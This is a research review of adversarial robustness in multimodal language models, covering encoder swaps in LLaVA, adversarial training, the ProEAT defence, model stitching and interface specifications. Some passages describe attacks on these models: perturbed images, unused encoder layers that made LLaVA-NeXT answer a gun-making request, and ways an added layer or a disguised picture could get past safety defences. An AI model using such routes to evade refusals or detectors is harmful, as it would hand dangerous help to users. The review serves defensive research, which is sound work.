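In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They ran LLaVA's usual two stages of training with each of several robust encoders that didn't have this constraint. These are refitted swaps, since the connector and language model could both adapt to the new encoder.

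Their best results came from the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which other researchers had trained from the start on perturbed versions of captioned web images. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder. AdvXL-G is larger and had similar training, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is smaller and was trained only on ImageNet.

The strongest attack in the study first perturbs each picture using several correct captions or answers as references. If the model still does well on a picture, the attack runs on it again at higher numerical precision. The perturbation limit is 8/255. The caption scores below use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four tests.

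| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, strongest attack | Questions, clean | Questions, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L scored more than three times as high as FARE on captions under attack, and it also scored higher on clean images. Retraining LLaVA isn't enough by itself, because LLaVA was also retrained with ViT-B/16, which did worse than FARE.

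The extra ImageNet training seems to have lowered caption scores. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are the same size, but only one of them had this training. The model without it scored 100.0 on clean images and 44.2 under attack, compared with 82.9 and 32.9 for the model with it.

These comparisons depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Under a simpler attack with the same limit of 8/255, which used a single reference caption, FARE had a caption score of 38.98 and AdvXLCLIP-L had 64.10. Under the strongest attack, FARE's score fell by two thirds, to 13.03, and AdvXLCLIP-L's fell by about a third, to 41.57.

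These results don't establish that compatibility is what limits FARE. FARE had two passes of adversarial training on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on web-scale data from the beginning, so the amount and variety of training could explain the gap. A similar comparison by Wang and colleagues has the same problem. Their encoder, also adversarially trained from scratch on web data, correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures under perturbations of 4/255, compared with 35.4% for FARE, but it was also larger. Training an encoder on web-scale data with FARE's loss would separate the two explanations.

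It is also unclear how much retraining the FARE and Sim-CLIP versions of LLaVA had. Malik, Naseer and Khan describe them as plug-and-play baselines but also include them in a comparison "under standard two-stage LLaVA training". If those two encoders were swapped in without retraining, AdvXLCLIP-L could have done better partly because its language model was able to adapt to the new encoder.

### Old attacks and new attacks

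Testing a new encoder with attack pictures made for the old one can make the new encoder look more robust than it is. In the same study, Malik, Naseer and Khan ran a set of experiments in which they fine-tuned all of the language model's weights. They made perturbed pictures for LLaVA with CLIP and showed them to LLaVA with FARE. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the caption score on COCO, a standard set of photographs, was 114.1, close to the clean score of about 117. Pictures made for the FARE version lowered its score to 19.1.

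Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Pictures made for FARE reduced the CLIP version's score to 44.9. This makes sense if CLIP has most of FARE's weaknesses and many others.

Changing the language model gives much less protection from old attacks than changing the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial pictures to attack OpenFlamingo with CLIP, then showed them to LLaVA with CLIP. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 on clean pictures to 25.5, even though the two systems have different connectors and language models. An attacker could therefore keep using old adversarial pictures after a language model swap, unless the connector or the new language model stopped them.

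Robustness to small perturbations also doesn't make a model robust to ordinary changes in a picture. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that caption scores fell between the mildest and most severe levels of simulated fog by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. With reduced contrast, they fell by 31%, 94% and 95%. The robust encoders did better than CLIP on some other changes, including JPEG compression. A developer who replaced the encoder for safety reasons would need to check that the system still worked on the pictures its users take.

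### A linear test for choosing an encoder

Training a LLaVA model around every candidate encoder would be expensive, so Malik, Naseer and Khan first used a cheaper test. It looks for a matrix W that turns the new encoder's output into something close to CLIP's:

F(x) = W E′(x) ≈ E(x)

The researchers train only W, on ImageNet pictures, and keep both encoders frozen. If the fit is good, F(x) can be compared with CLIP's text vectors, and the picture is assigned the class name whose vector is closest. They then perturb each picture by up to 1/255 to push F(x) away from the vector for the correct name. An encoder passes if it still classifies most pictures correctly.

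The paper measures the error for training W in two ways, using the cosine between F(x) and E(x) in the main text and the squared distance in the printed algorithm. The choice hardly affects classification, which depends only on angles. It would matter to a developer who wanted to put W in front of an old connector, because the cosine version, like TeCoA, does not constrain the lengths of the vectors.

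AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on the test, and encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the test and found that the smaller ImageNet encoders scored below 60% under attack on every dataset. This ranking matched the later results in LLaVA, where AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G were far more robust than ViT-B/16.

That is encouraging, but the prediction rests on two successes and one failure, and the encoder that failed was also much smaller. The published test results don't include AdvXLCLIP-L, which turned out to be the best encoder of its size. A larger set of encoders, including some that pass the test but fail in LLaVA or the reverse, would show how reliable the test is.

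The test is also a poor measure of safety, because it checks whether a linear map preserves the information needed to name objects. In the two-number model, a map fitted on harmless pictures preserved the content perfectly but lost the harm signal. To make the test useful for a defended connector, a developer could include harmful pictures when fitting W and check whether a detector trained on CLIP's features still recognized them in F(x). For a LLaVA connector, W would have to match the patch vectors as well as the whole-image vector.

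### Adversarial training around a fragile encoder

The experiment most relevant to connector defences applied adversarial training to LLaVA itself. During the second stage, Malik, Naseer and Khan perturbed each training picture to make the correct answer as unlikely as possible, then updated the model to give that answer anyway. The encoder stayed frozen, so only the connector and the language model (through LoRA) could learn to resist the perturbations. Each perturbation was limited to 4/255 and computed in three steps.

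| Encoder | Second-stage training | Captions, clean | Captions, strongest attack | Questions, clean | Questions, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| CLIP | adversarial | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 0.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ordinary | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | adversarial | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the clean caption score and left the model scoring almost zero under the strongest attack. (The paper gives both final scores in that row as zero. The values here are averages of its results for each test.) Even under the simpler attack at 4/255, the limit used in training, the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3.

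Adding adversarial training to the first stage, when only the connector trains, didn't solve the problem. The caption score was 60.8 on clean images and about 1 under the strongest attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan don't report a version with adversarial training in the first stage alone, which would be closer to ProEAT's connector step.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same second-stage training helped a little. The caption score under the strongest attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy rose by about four points. But when the researchers also trained the encoder this way, the caption score under attack was 35.1, lower than with no adversarial training of LLaVA. They conclude that this kind of training should be limited to the connector and language model, to preserve the encoder's existing robustness.

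The failure with CLIP matches an independent result from Wang and colleagues, who reported a "crashed" model after also training it to predict the correct words despite the perturbation. They too got an improvement when they started from a robust encoder.

There is a simple reason to expect this. A connector has access only to the encoder's output. Suppose an attacker can perturb a picture of a cat, x₁, until its features equal those of an unaltered picture of a bus, x₂:

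E(x₁ + δ) = E(x₂)

Then C(E(x₁ + δ)) = C(E(x₂)) for every connector C. The language model receives the same vectors for both images, so it can't call one a cat and the other a bus. Training it to do so pushes it towards vague answers that are less badly wrong, which would explain the loss of ability on clean images.

Real perturbations don't have to produce an exact match, but with CLIP they come closer than one might hope. Malik, Naseer and Khan compared the connector's outputs for clean and perturbed pictures and found an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 with the adversarially trained AdvXLCLIP-L.

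This limits what an invariance defence can do. In the worked example, the connector corrected the encoder's weakness by shrinking one sensitive direction, without losing useful information. In CLIP, the directions that attackers exploit probably also carry much of the picture's content, so a connector can't suppress them without making the model's image descriptions worse.

Adding random noise to each picture before the encoder processes it is a defense that needs no training. With ordinary CLIP, it raised the cosine from 0.53 to 0.71 and made performance under attack comparable to that of the robust encoders. It still helped when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many random samples. Malik, Naseer and Khan don't claim that it would withstand an attacker with full knowledge who adapted to it completely.

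### Why ProEAT did better

ProEAT also trained a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, and its attack success rates fell sharply while its accuracy rose slightly. The two results look contradictory, but the experiments differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | ProEAT | Malik, Naseer and Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Target for perturbed pictures | A stable connector output, then a refusal | The correct caption or answer |
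| Ordinary pictures in joint training | Included | Absent from the published formula |
| Main attacks | Text attacks and pictures with harmful content or writing | Pixel perturbations made with the model's gradients |
| Attacker's knowledge | Access through a public interface | All the weights |
| Main measure | Share of attacks that draw a harmful answer | Quality of captions and answers |

The training target is probably the most important difference. In ProEAT's joint training, every perturbed picture comes with a harmful question, and the right response is always to refuse. The language model can learn this from the question alone, even if the perturbation has completely scrambled the picture. It can't learn captioning that way, because the right caption depends on the picture.

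Ordinary examples would also have protected ProEAT's general ability. Malik, Naseer and Khan's formula for their second stage includes only perturbed examples, so that training did less to preserve their model's ability to caption clean images. This could explain part of the fall from 100.3 to 54.8, but not why robustness failed to improve.

The attacks differ just as much. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the model but cannot access its weights. Their test with BAP is closer to the other study, but BAP changes the text as well as the image, and an attack still succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. A model can refuse every harmful request and still misidentify the object in a perturbed image.

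The two studies are therefore consistent if most of ProEAT's protection comes from learned refusals, as the experiments on Bunny also suggested. If so, ProEAT's connector doesn't make the content of a perturbed picture reliable, and a defence that needs that content would remain vulnerable. For example, an attacker might disguise a dangerous picture so that it doesn't trigger a refusal. Running the strongest captioning attack on a ProEAT-trained LLaVA would test this explanation directly.

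ProEAT outperformed the robust encoder FARE, but this comparison also depends on the test. FARE barely reduced FigStep's success rate, as expected, because it was trained to ignore small perturbations and FigStep images contain none. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, replacing CLIP with FARE lowered LLaVA's score on questions about written words from 37.1 to 27.6, but that loss was evidently too small to stop the model from reading FigStep's large letters. If lost detail explains ProEAT's 4%, its connector must have lost considerably more than FARE did.

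Accuracy in that comparison was 55% with no defence, 50% with FARE and 53% with ProEAT. The fully trained LLaVA reached 57.7%, so the 53% is some evidence that the comparison used the version of ProEAT that trains only the connector, despite the duplicated attack rates.

Malik, Naseer and Khan also ran one test of harmful output. They paired perturbed pictures with about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw toxic text, and an automatic classifier counted the toxic answers:

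| Perturbation limit | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 | 261 |

Most of the improvement came from the encoder. Adversarial training of the connector and language model removed only another 10 to 21 toxic answers. FARE helped at the lower perturbation limits but did worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255, which is 32 times the limit it was trained with. A developer who used FARE as a safety measure would need to know how large a perturbation an attacker might use.

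Small differences in this table may not mean much. The count for CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the perturbation limit rose from 16/255 to 64/255. A perfect attack could never do worse with the higher limit, because every perturbation allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255. The table also has no row for ordinary CLIP with adversarial training, the combination closest to ProEAT.

### Taking features from a different layer

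A developer can change the connector's input without replacing the encoder, by using the output of a different layer. CLIP has 24 layers, and LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the output of the next-to-last one. Earlier layers produce vectors of the same width, so the connector accepts them without modification. Developers sometimes stop at an earlier layer to save time.

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 with image features from encoder layers not used in training. The prompts combined harmless pictures with harmful written requests, and all the weights stayed unchanged. All three models became more likely to give harmful answers with these features. For instance, LLaVA-NeXT refused to explain how to make a gun when the request came with a picture of cars, but it began to give instructions when the features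 came from layer 10 or 11.

This amounts to a drop-in swap of the encoder, and it weakened the language model's own safety training. The request was in plain text and the picture was harmless, so the connector had nothing dangerous to detect. The answers remained coherent and relevant, so a developer who checked only whether the system still worked after such a change could easily miss the loss of safety.

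Bachu and colleagues' explanation is that safety training used image vectors from one layer, and vectors from another layer put the language model in a state where it hadn't learned to refuse. If they're right, a new encoder could have the same effect whenever its features differ enough from those used in safety training. This could happen even if the connector has a working detector, because a detector for dangerous pictures would let the picture of cars through.

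Their remedy is to repeat the safety training with features from the layer in question. They froze the encoder and the connector and trained the language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for safe answers. This reduced the attack success rate by up to 48% and a toxicity score by up to 34%. The result is evidence that retraining can restore safety after the connector's input changes, but only the language model was retrained, so replacing it would undo the improvement.

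### The best encoder for one model may not suit another

Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, tested whether a developer can choose an encoder for a large language model by trying it with a small one first. They used models that control robots, which take pictures and an instruction and produce movements instead of text. They put four encoders into SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters, and π0.5, which has 3.3 billion. In every case they trained a new linear connector and froze everything else, so these were refitted swaps.

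The study measures capability, and it contains no safety test. The score is the error in predicting movements from recorded demonstrations, so lower is better:

| Encoder | SmolVLA, spatial tasks | SmolVLA, object tasks | π0.5, spatial tasks | π0.5, object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2 | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |

SigLIP did better than DINOv2 on both sets of tasks in the small model. In the large one, DINOv2 did better on the spatial tasks, and the two were nearly tied on the object tasks. The same encoder was the worst of the four in both models, so the small model could still help a developer rule out a poor choice.

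The differences between the two leading encoders are small, about 1% to 8%, and the method of attaching them had a much larger effect. When Zeng and She passed each model's original encoder through the same new connector, the error rose by 45% to 56% in SmolVLA and fell by about half in π0.5. The ranking might therefore change with a different connector or longer training. Neither model could complete the tasks in simulation, because both had learned to control a different robot.

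The study supports checking any encoder-swap result from one language model on the language model that will actually be used. That applies to the linear test above, which involves no language model. Each of Zeng and She's runs took less than six GPU-hours, so a developer with a defended connector could run a similar trial without much compute and add harmful pictures to the evaluation.

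## Stitching experiments: when networks fit together, does robustness carry over?

Malik, Naseer and Khan's linear test estimates how well one encoder's features can replace CLIP's before anyone builds a LLaVA model around them. Model stitching is a more direct test. It passes the output of one trained network's early layers through a small trainable layer and into the late layers of another network. Most of this research uses image classifiers, and none of the experiments below involves a safety-trained connector, but some measure how much robustness to attack remains in the joined network.

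### The stitching layer and how to train it

Take two trained networks, f and g, and divide each into early and late layers. The stitched network is

h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

where T is the stitching layer. Training changes only T, with both networks frozen. T is usually a single matrix plus an offset, applied separately to each position in the picture. It has to be simple, because a powerful T could learn the task by itself and would then fit almost any two networks together. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the result as a stitching penalty, the error of h minus the error of g. If g is wrong about 5% of pictures and h about 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

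Researchers have three main ways to train T:

- Task training reduces the error of h on the correct label for each picture.
- Join matching reduces |T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)|², the distance between the stitched features and g's own features at the join.
- Final matching reduces |h(x) − g(x)|², where h(x) and g(x) are the features in the last layer, before any classifier.

Join matching and final matching need no labels, but they penalize different errors. Suppose g's late layers multiply one feature by 100 and ignore another. Join matching penalizes an error of 0.01 equally in either feature. In final matching, that error becomes 1 in the amplified feature and disappears in the ignored one.

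A LLaVA-style model has the same form as h, with the encoder E as the early layers, the connector C as T and the language model L as the late layers. But it differs from a stitched network in three important ways. First, L has no early layers that process pictures, so an ordinary connector has no g_early(x) to match, and developers train it on captions and answers instead. This is task training, the method that critics of stitching trust least. Second, LLaVA's second stage also trains the language model, whereas stitching keeps both networks fixed. Third, LLaVA-1.5's connector has about 80 times as many weights as the largest single-matrix stitching layer for ResNet-18, the classifier in many of these experiments, so it has more room to learn things that neither network had learned.

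A developer who replaces the encoder of a working system can use the old encoder's features as a target for matching. The two-number model used this kind of join matching. In either case, the developer trains T after choosing the two networks, so stitching results are evidence about refitted swaps, not drop-in swaps.

### From small classifiers to large vision models

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier. In 2021, two groups turned the method into a general test of similarity. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik and colleagues distinguished representational similarity, which compares networks' features, from functional similarity, which compares what networks do with them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point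 out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), that either can occur without the other.

Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found penalties of up to 3%. The penalty was up to 5% when one network had learned its features from labelled pictures and the other from unlabelled ones. As a control, they took the early layers from an untrained network. The penalty was then high, especially when the join was late, so T alone could not account for the low penalties between trained networks.

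They also trained a network only to separate animals from objects, then stitched its early layers to a network that recognized ten classes. The first half of the animal-object network's layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, but training on such coarse labels could affect the later layers. LLaVA takes its features from the next-to-last layer of the encoder, where the training task has more influence. A new encoder might therefore have discarded distinctions between harmful and harmless pictures that its own training didn't reward.

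These networks were small, and each pair usually learned from the same dataset. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, tested large encoders of the kind that multimodal models use. Their main pair was DINOv2, trained on pictures without text, and SigLIP2, trained on pictures with captions. Each has 24 layers. For T they chose a two-layer network like LLaVA-1.5's connector. The task was to sort satellite pictures into 62 categories, and the table gives accuracy:

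| Training of T | DINOv2 into SigLIP2, layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training only | 25.1% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 38.7% |
| Join matching, then task training | 33.1% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 35.8% |
| Final matching, then task training | 51.7% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 53.8% |

Final matching doubled the accuracy of the DINOv2-to-SigLIP2 combination at layer 2, while the two networks and the design of T stayed the same. Mai and colleagues explain that in task training, the error signal has to pass back through all the frozen later layers to reach T. Join matching avoids this, but small mismatches at the join grow as they pass through those layers.

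Task training contributed almost nothing to the 51.7%, since final matching alone, with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the output, already reached 51.4%. Join matching alone reached 49.4%, and the task training that followed lowered accuracy by 16 points. Poor results after refitting a connector on captions therefore don't show that the new encoder lacks the necessary information. Matching the final features that the language model produces with the old encoder might give a much better starting point, although nobody has tested this with a defended connector.

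### The self-stitch control

A stitched network can also do well simply because T learned something about satellite pictures. To check this, Mai and colleagues ran a self-stitch control, in which they inserted the same kind of layer into a single network, so that f and g were identical, and trained it in the same way.

About five sixths of the improvement came from training the extra layer, T. A linear classifier on SigLIP2's ordinary features was 53.5% accurate. The control, which inserted T at layer 22 of SigLIP2, raised that to 68.9%, and replacing the layers before T with DINOv2's raised it to 71.8%. DINOv2 reached 69.9% with its own control, so the combined network was only about 2 points more accurate than the better control. The published tables begin the control at layer 6, which makes the 51.7% at layer 2 harder to interpret.

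Many individual decisions can change even when average accuracy rises only slightly. A network that joined SigLIP2's early layers to DINOv2's late layers at layer 22 was 72.2% accurate on 1,612 test pictures. It corrected 163 of the DINOv2 control's mistakes but made 126 new ones. It also misclassified 40 pictures that both controls had classified correctly. Similarly, a refitted detector could become more accurate overall but start to miss dangerous pictures that it used to catch.

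The choice of early network matters more than the choice of late network. Joining SigLIP2's early layers to CLIP's late layers gave 71.9% at layer 22, but the reverse combination gave only 62.9%, below the SigLIP2 control. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak encoder discards information that a stronger network can't recover. A good connector can't recover that information for a safety detector either.

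The result also depends on how expressive T is. When DINOv2 was stitched into SigLIP2 at layer 2, a single matrix reached 26.1%, about half the two-layer network's score. At layer 22, the matrix scored only 2 points lower than the network.

One experiment suggests that a layer refitted on ordinary pictures can preserve distinctions it wasn't specifically trained to preserve. Mai and colleagues trained T by final matching on LLaVA-1.5's general training pictures instead of satellite pictures. At layer 22, accuracy on the satellite task was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for the specialized version. On a test of moth and butterfly species, the general version did as well or better. However, the researchers trained a new classifier on labelled pictures after each refit. The information was still there, but the experiment doesn't show that an existing classifier could use it, as a detector kept from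 the old system would have to.

Mai and colleagues also used stitching inside a LLaVA-style model. A model with both CLIP and DINOv2 performs better than one with CLIP alone, but its encoders need twice as much computation. When the two encoders shared their first 22 layers, the extra computation fell to 4.3%, and the model kept 45% of the performance gain on average, ranging from 12% on one type of question to 83% on a reasoning test. The researchers trained the rest of the system around the stitched encoders, so the result applies to retrained systems. The experiment included no safety test.

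### Why a good fit can mislead

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) took every ordered pair of 16 small classifiers and joined each layer of one to each layer of the other. Almost any layer worked when connected to a layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even when the two were far apart. For example, features from near the end of one network could replace those near the beginning of another. The researchers had expected high accuracy only where the layers roughly corresponded.

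One explanation is that the features still contain enough information to identify the class, and T only has to pass it on. Another is that T produces unnatural features that happen to trigger the right answer, which Hernandez and colleagues call "hacking". They found that features from task training were usually further from the receiving network's normal features than those from join matching, but not by enough to show which explanation is right.

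Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for the second explanation. They first tested whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network, as any measure of similarity should. Join matching did so every time. Task training did so 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and only 24% of the time in a small vision transformer.

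They then trained detectors to recognize a particular layer's normal features. In most cases, the detectors could tell the output of a task-trained T from the layer's usual features almost perfectly. This happened even with some self-stitched layers, where T started training by passing the features through unchanged and could have continued to do so. Whenever join matching produced an accurate network, it also produced normal features.

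If connectors behave similarly, caption training could produce vectors that support good descriptions but differ from any the language model received in safety training. This is an inference from classifiers, but it is consistent with Bachu and colleagues' finding that LLaVA refused less often when its image features came from a layer it wasn't trained on.

Balogh and Jelasity still accept task training as a way to show that two networks are not similar, reasoning that even this forgiving method sometimes fails. The later result at layer 2 weakens that argument. Task training failed there but final matching succeeded with the same pair of networks, so the failure came at least partly from the training method.

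Two networks can also fit together while relying on different evidence. Smith and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks trained to use different visual cues, such as colour. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reproduced this in a more extreme case. They trained a network on pictures in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. It did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures, so it had learned little except the pixel. Its features still stitched well into the deep layers of a normal classifier.

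T can even pick up a cue that neither network has learned. In another experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined two ordinary networks and added the coloured pixels only when training T. The stitched network agreed more with the normal classifier when the pixels matched the classes than when the researchers shuffled them, so T had learned to use the pixels.

The same thing could happen when a developer repairs a detector by adding harmful pictures to the refitting data. If those pictures all come from one website, they may share a watermark or compression style, and the refitted connector could learn to detect that feature instead of the harmful content. It would do well on held-out pictures from the same website and fail on pictures from elsewhere. Testing on harmful pictures from a different source would expose the problem.

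### Accuracy under attack

In an earlier study, *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (2023), Balogh and Jelasity stitched ordinary classifiers to classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained. They used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They measured accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and repeated each experiment three times.

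On clean pictures, every combination worked at every layer. The stitched network's accuracy was either between those of the two original networks or higher than both. By this measure, robust and ordinary networks are functionally similar.

Accuracy under attack was a different matter. The study plots it against the position of the join, and the table summarizes those curves:

| Early layers | Late layers | Robustness when T trains on clean pictures | Robustness when T trains on attacked pictures |
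|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Falls sharply at early joins, survives near the output | Survives |
| Robust | Ordinary | Survives only near the output | Survives only near the output |
| Ordinary | Robust | Disappears after the first few layers | Survives partly, if the join is very close to the input |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | None to preserve | None gained |

Balogh and Jelasity think networks are easier to join near the output because the earlier layers have already grouped pictures by class. The remaining layers mainly have to give each group the right label, which is much the same job in a robust network and an ordinary one.

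The table matches the LLaVA experiments fairly well. Much of a robust encoder's robustness carries over, as it did when Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Malik, Naseer and Khan adversarially trained the parts behind CLIP and found that an ordinary encoder limits the robustness of everything after it. But the comparison is loose, because a language model does far more processing after the join than the last few layers of a classifier do.

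The row for two ordinary networks also helps explain why Malik, Naseer and Khan's adversarial training failed. When Balogh and Jelasity trained T only on attacked pictures, the stitched network assigned most pictures to a single class. Assigning every picture to one class gives 10% accuracy under any attack, because there are ten equally common classes. When half the training pictures were clean, ordinary accuracy recovered for joins near the output, but accuracy under attack stayed close to zero. Adding clean pictures to Malik, Naseer and Khan's training might likewise have preserved their model's captions without making the model robust.

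The self-stitch control gave the most worrying result for a defended connector. Balogh and Jelasity inserted T into a single robust network and trained T for accuracy on clean pictures. Clean accuracy rose at almost every layer. Robustness fell sharply when T was in the first half of the network but survived when T was near the output, as it had with two different robust networks. Incompatibility could not explain the loss, because both halves came from the same network.

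The worked example shows how one small layer can do this. There, the defended connector had weights diag(0.1, 1), which suppressed the direction in which the encoder was most sensitive. If that direction also helps with the ordinary task, a new layer can restore it:

diag(10, 1) × diag(0.1, 1) × diag(10, 1) = diag(10, 1)

From right to left, these are the encoder, the defended connector and the new layer. The worst-case gain is back to 10, its value without the defence. A developer who adds a layer to an invariance defence and trains that layer on clean pictures could therefore remove the protection without changing the encoder, the language model or any of the connector's original weights.

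Training T on attacked pictures largely prevented the loss in robust networks. The equivalent for a connector would be to include attacked pictures in every refit, not only in the original safety training. The classifier results suggest this would work much better with a robust encoder than an ordinary one.

### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

High accuracy on clean pictures led Balogh and Jelasity to call robust and ordinary networks functionally similar in that respect. Athanasiadis and colleagues questioned this conclusion with a stricter test, based on what the early network ignores. For each training picture x, they started from random noise and adjusted it for 200 steps until the early network represented it almost exactly like x. In symbols, they looked for an input x′ with

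|f_early(x′) − f_early(x)| / |f_early(x)| ≤ ρ

for some small ρ. They trained T on these inputs, using the late network's own response to x′ as the target, and then tested the result on ordinary pictures.

An invented example shows why this reveals a difference. Suppose one encoder recognizes guns by their shape, a, and another by the surrounding shooting range, b. In the ordinary photographs, a and b are always equal, either both 1 or both −1. Join matching with a single multiplier T minimizes the average of (Ta − b)². This gives T = 1 with no error, so the two encoders look identical.

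Now keep a fixed and let b vary independently around zero. The first encoder can't detect the change, but the second can. The average error becomes

T² × average(a²) + average(b²)

which is smallest at T = 0. When the researcher tests this T on ordinary photographs, its output is always zero, and the mismatch becomes obvious. If both encoders had used shape, T would have stayed at 1. The difference matters for safety because an attacker can choose a picture in which the cues disagree, such as a gun on a kitchen table.

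Athanasiadis and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a finer measure. If p and q are the lists of class probabilities from the late network's original model and from the stitched network, their agreement is

p · q / max(p · p, q · q)

With two classes, p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4) give the same answer, so they would count equally toward accuracy. But their agreement is 0.58/0.82, or about 71%.

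The experiments covered every combination of robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks, with three random starts. The robust networks were trained on an equal mix of clean images and images perturbed by up to 8/255, the limit ProEAT also uses. In the usual test with clean images, agreement in all combinations changed smoothly as the join moved from one end of the network to the other. With the stricter training inputs, agreement fell more sharply between robust and ordinary networks, and was highest between two robust networks. The same pattern appeared in other types of network and on larger images.

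The researchers then trained T only on attacked pictures. When the late network was an ordinary ResNet-18, matching its predicted probabilities failed, but matching its internal features still worked in the usual test. Here too, whether two networks appeared compatible depended on the training method.

Because these experiments measure agreement with the late network rather than accuracy under attack, they can't establish how much protection a mixed network would keep, which the 2023 study measured directly. They do explain how two networks can match on clean pictures and still respond differently to inputs chosen by an attacker.

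*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) gives a reason for caution about assuming that robust networks are more alike, and that a defence might therefore be easier to move between two robust encoders than between two ordinary ones. As the networks being compared became more robust, their predictions on ordinary pictures agreed less. Their internal features became more similar on ImageNet, but on two smaller datasets only one of four measures showed a significant trend.

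The disagreement arose in the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. This suggests that a developer with a detector built on a robust encoder could keep the features and retrain only the classifier. Relabelling Q-MLLM's codebook entries would be a smaller fix of the same kind. Both suggestions are inferences, because Klabunde and colleagues didn't test harmful images or multimodal models.

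### Specifying an interface before training

Stitching tries to connect networks that developers trained without regard to each other. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes agreeing on the connection before training. A public specification would define where one network hands over to another, what the vectors at that point mean and what the receiving network must be able to do with them. Developers could then train encoders and receivers separately, and combine or swap them without fitting a layer between them.

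In the simplest experiment, eight tiny networks learned to look up the value paired with a key, and each passed its intermediate result through four numbers. Four networks trained only on the task, while the other four also had to give those numbers a shared meaning. All eight solved the task perfectly on their own. When Bagheri passed the four numbers from one network to another without adjustment, accuracy was 100% among the networks trained to share a meaning and 35.65% among the rest. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only four networks, and Bagheri's interval for it runs from 28 to 100 percentage points.

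A larger test used two types of image network, ten ResNets and ten ConvNeXts trained later to the same specification. All 200 pairings between the two types used the vectors without adjustment. Average performance was about 0.02 below an ideal reference in each direction, within the limit of 0.03 Bagheri had set before the final test.

But meeting the specification did not guarantee a harmless swap. In a separate group of networks, Bagheri used a score based on squared error to compare how each network did with its own vectors and with another network's. Vectors from ResNets lowered the ConvNeXts' score from 0.485 to 0.361, while vectors from ConvNeXts raised the ResNets' score from 0.388 to 0.473. Because the effect differed by direction, a developer would have to measure it in the direction of the actual swap.

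In the experiment most relevant to safety, each input had four properties, each with four possible values. The networks needed all four for their own task, but the specification covered only three. Those three transferred between networks with 95.3% accuracy. The fourth transferred with 25.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing, although it could be recovered almost perfectly within each network.

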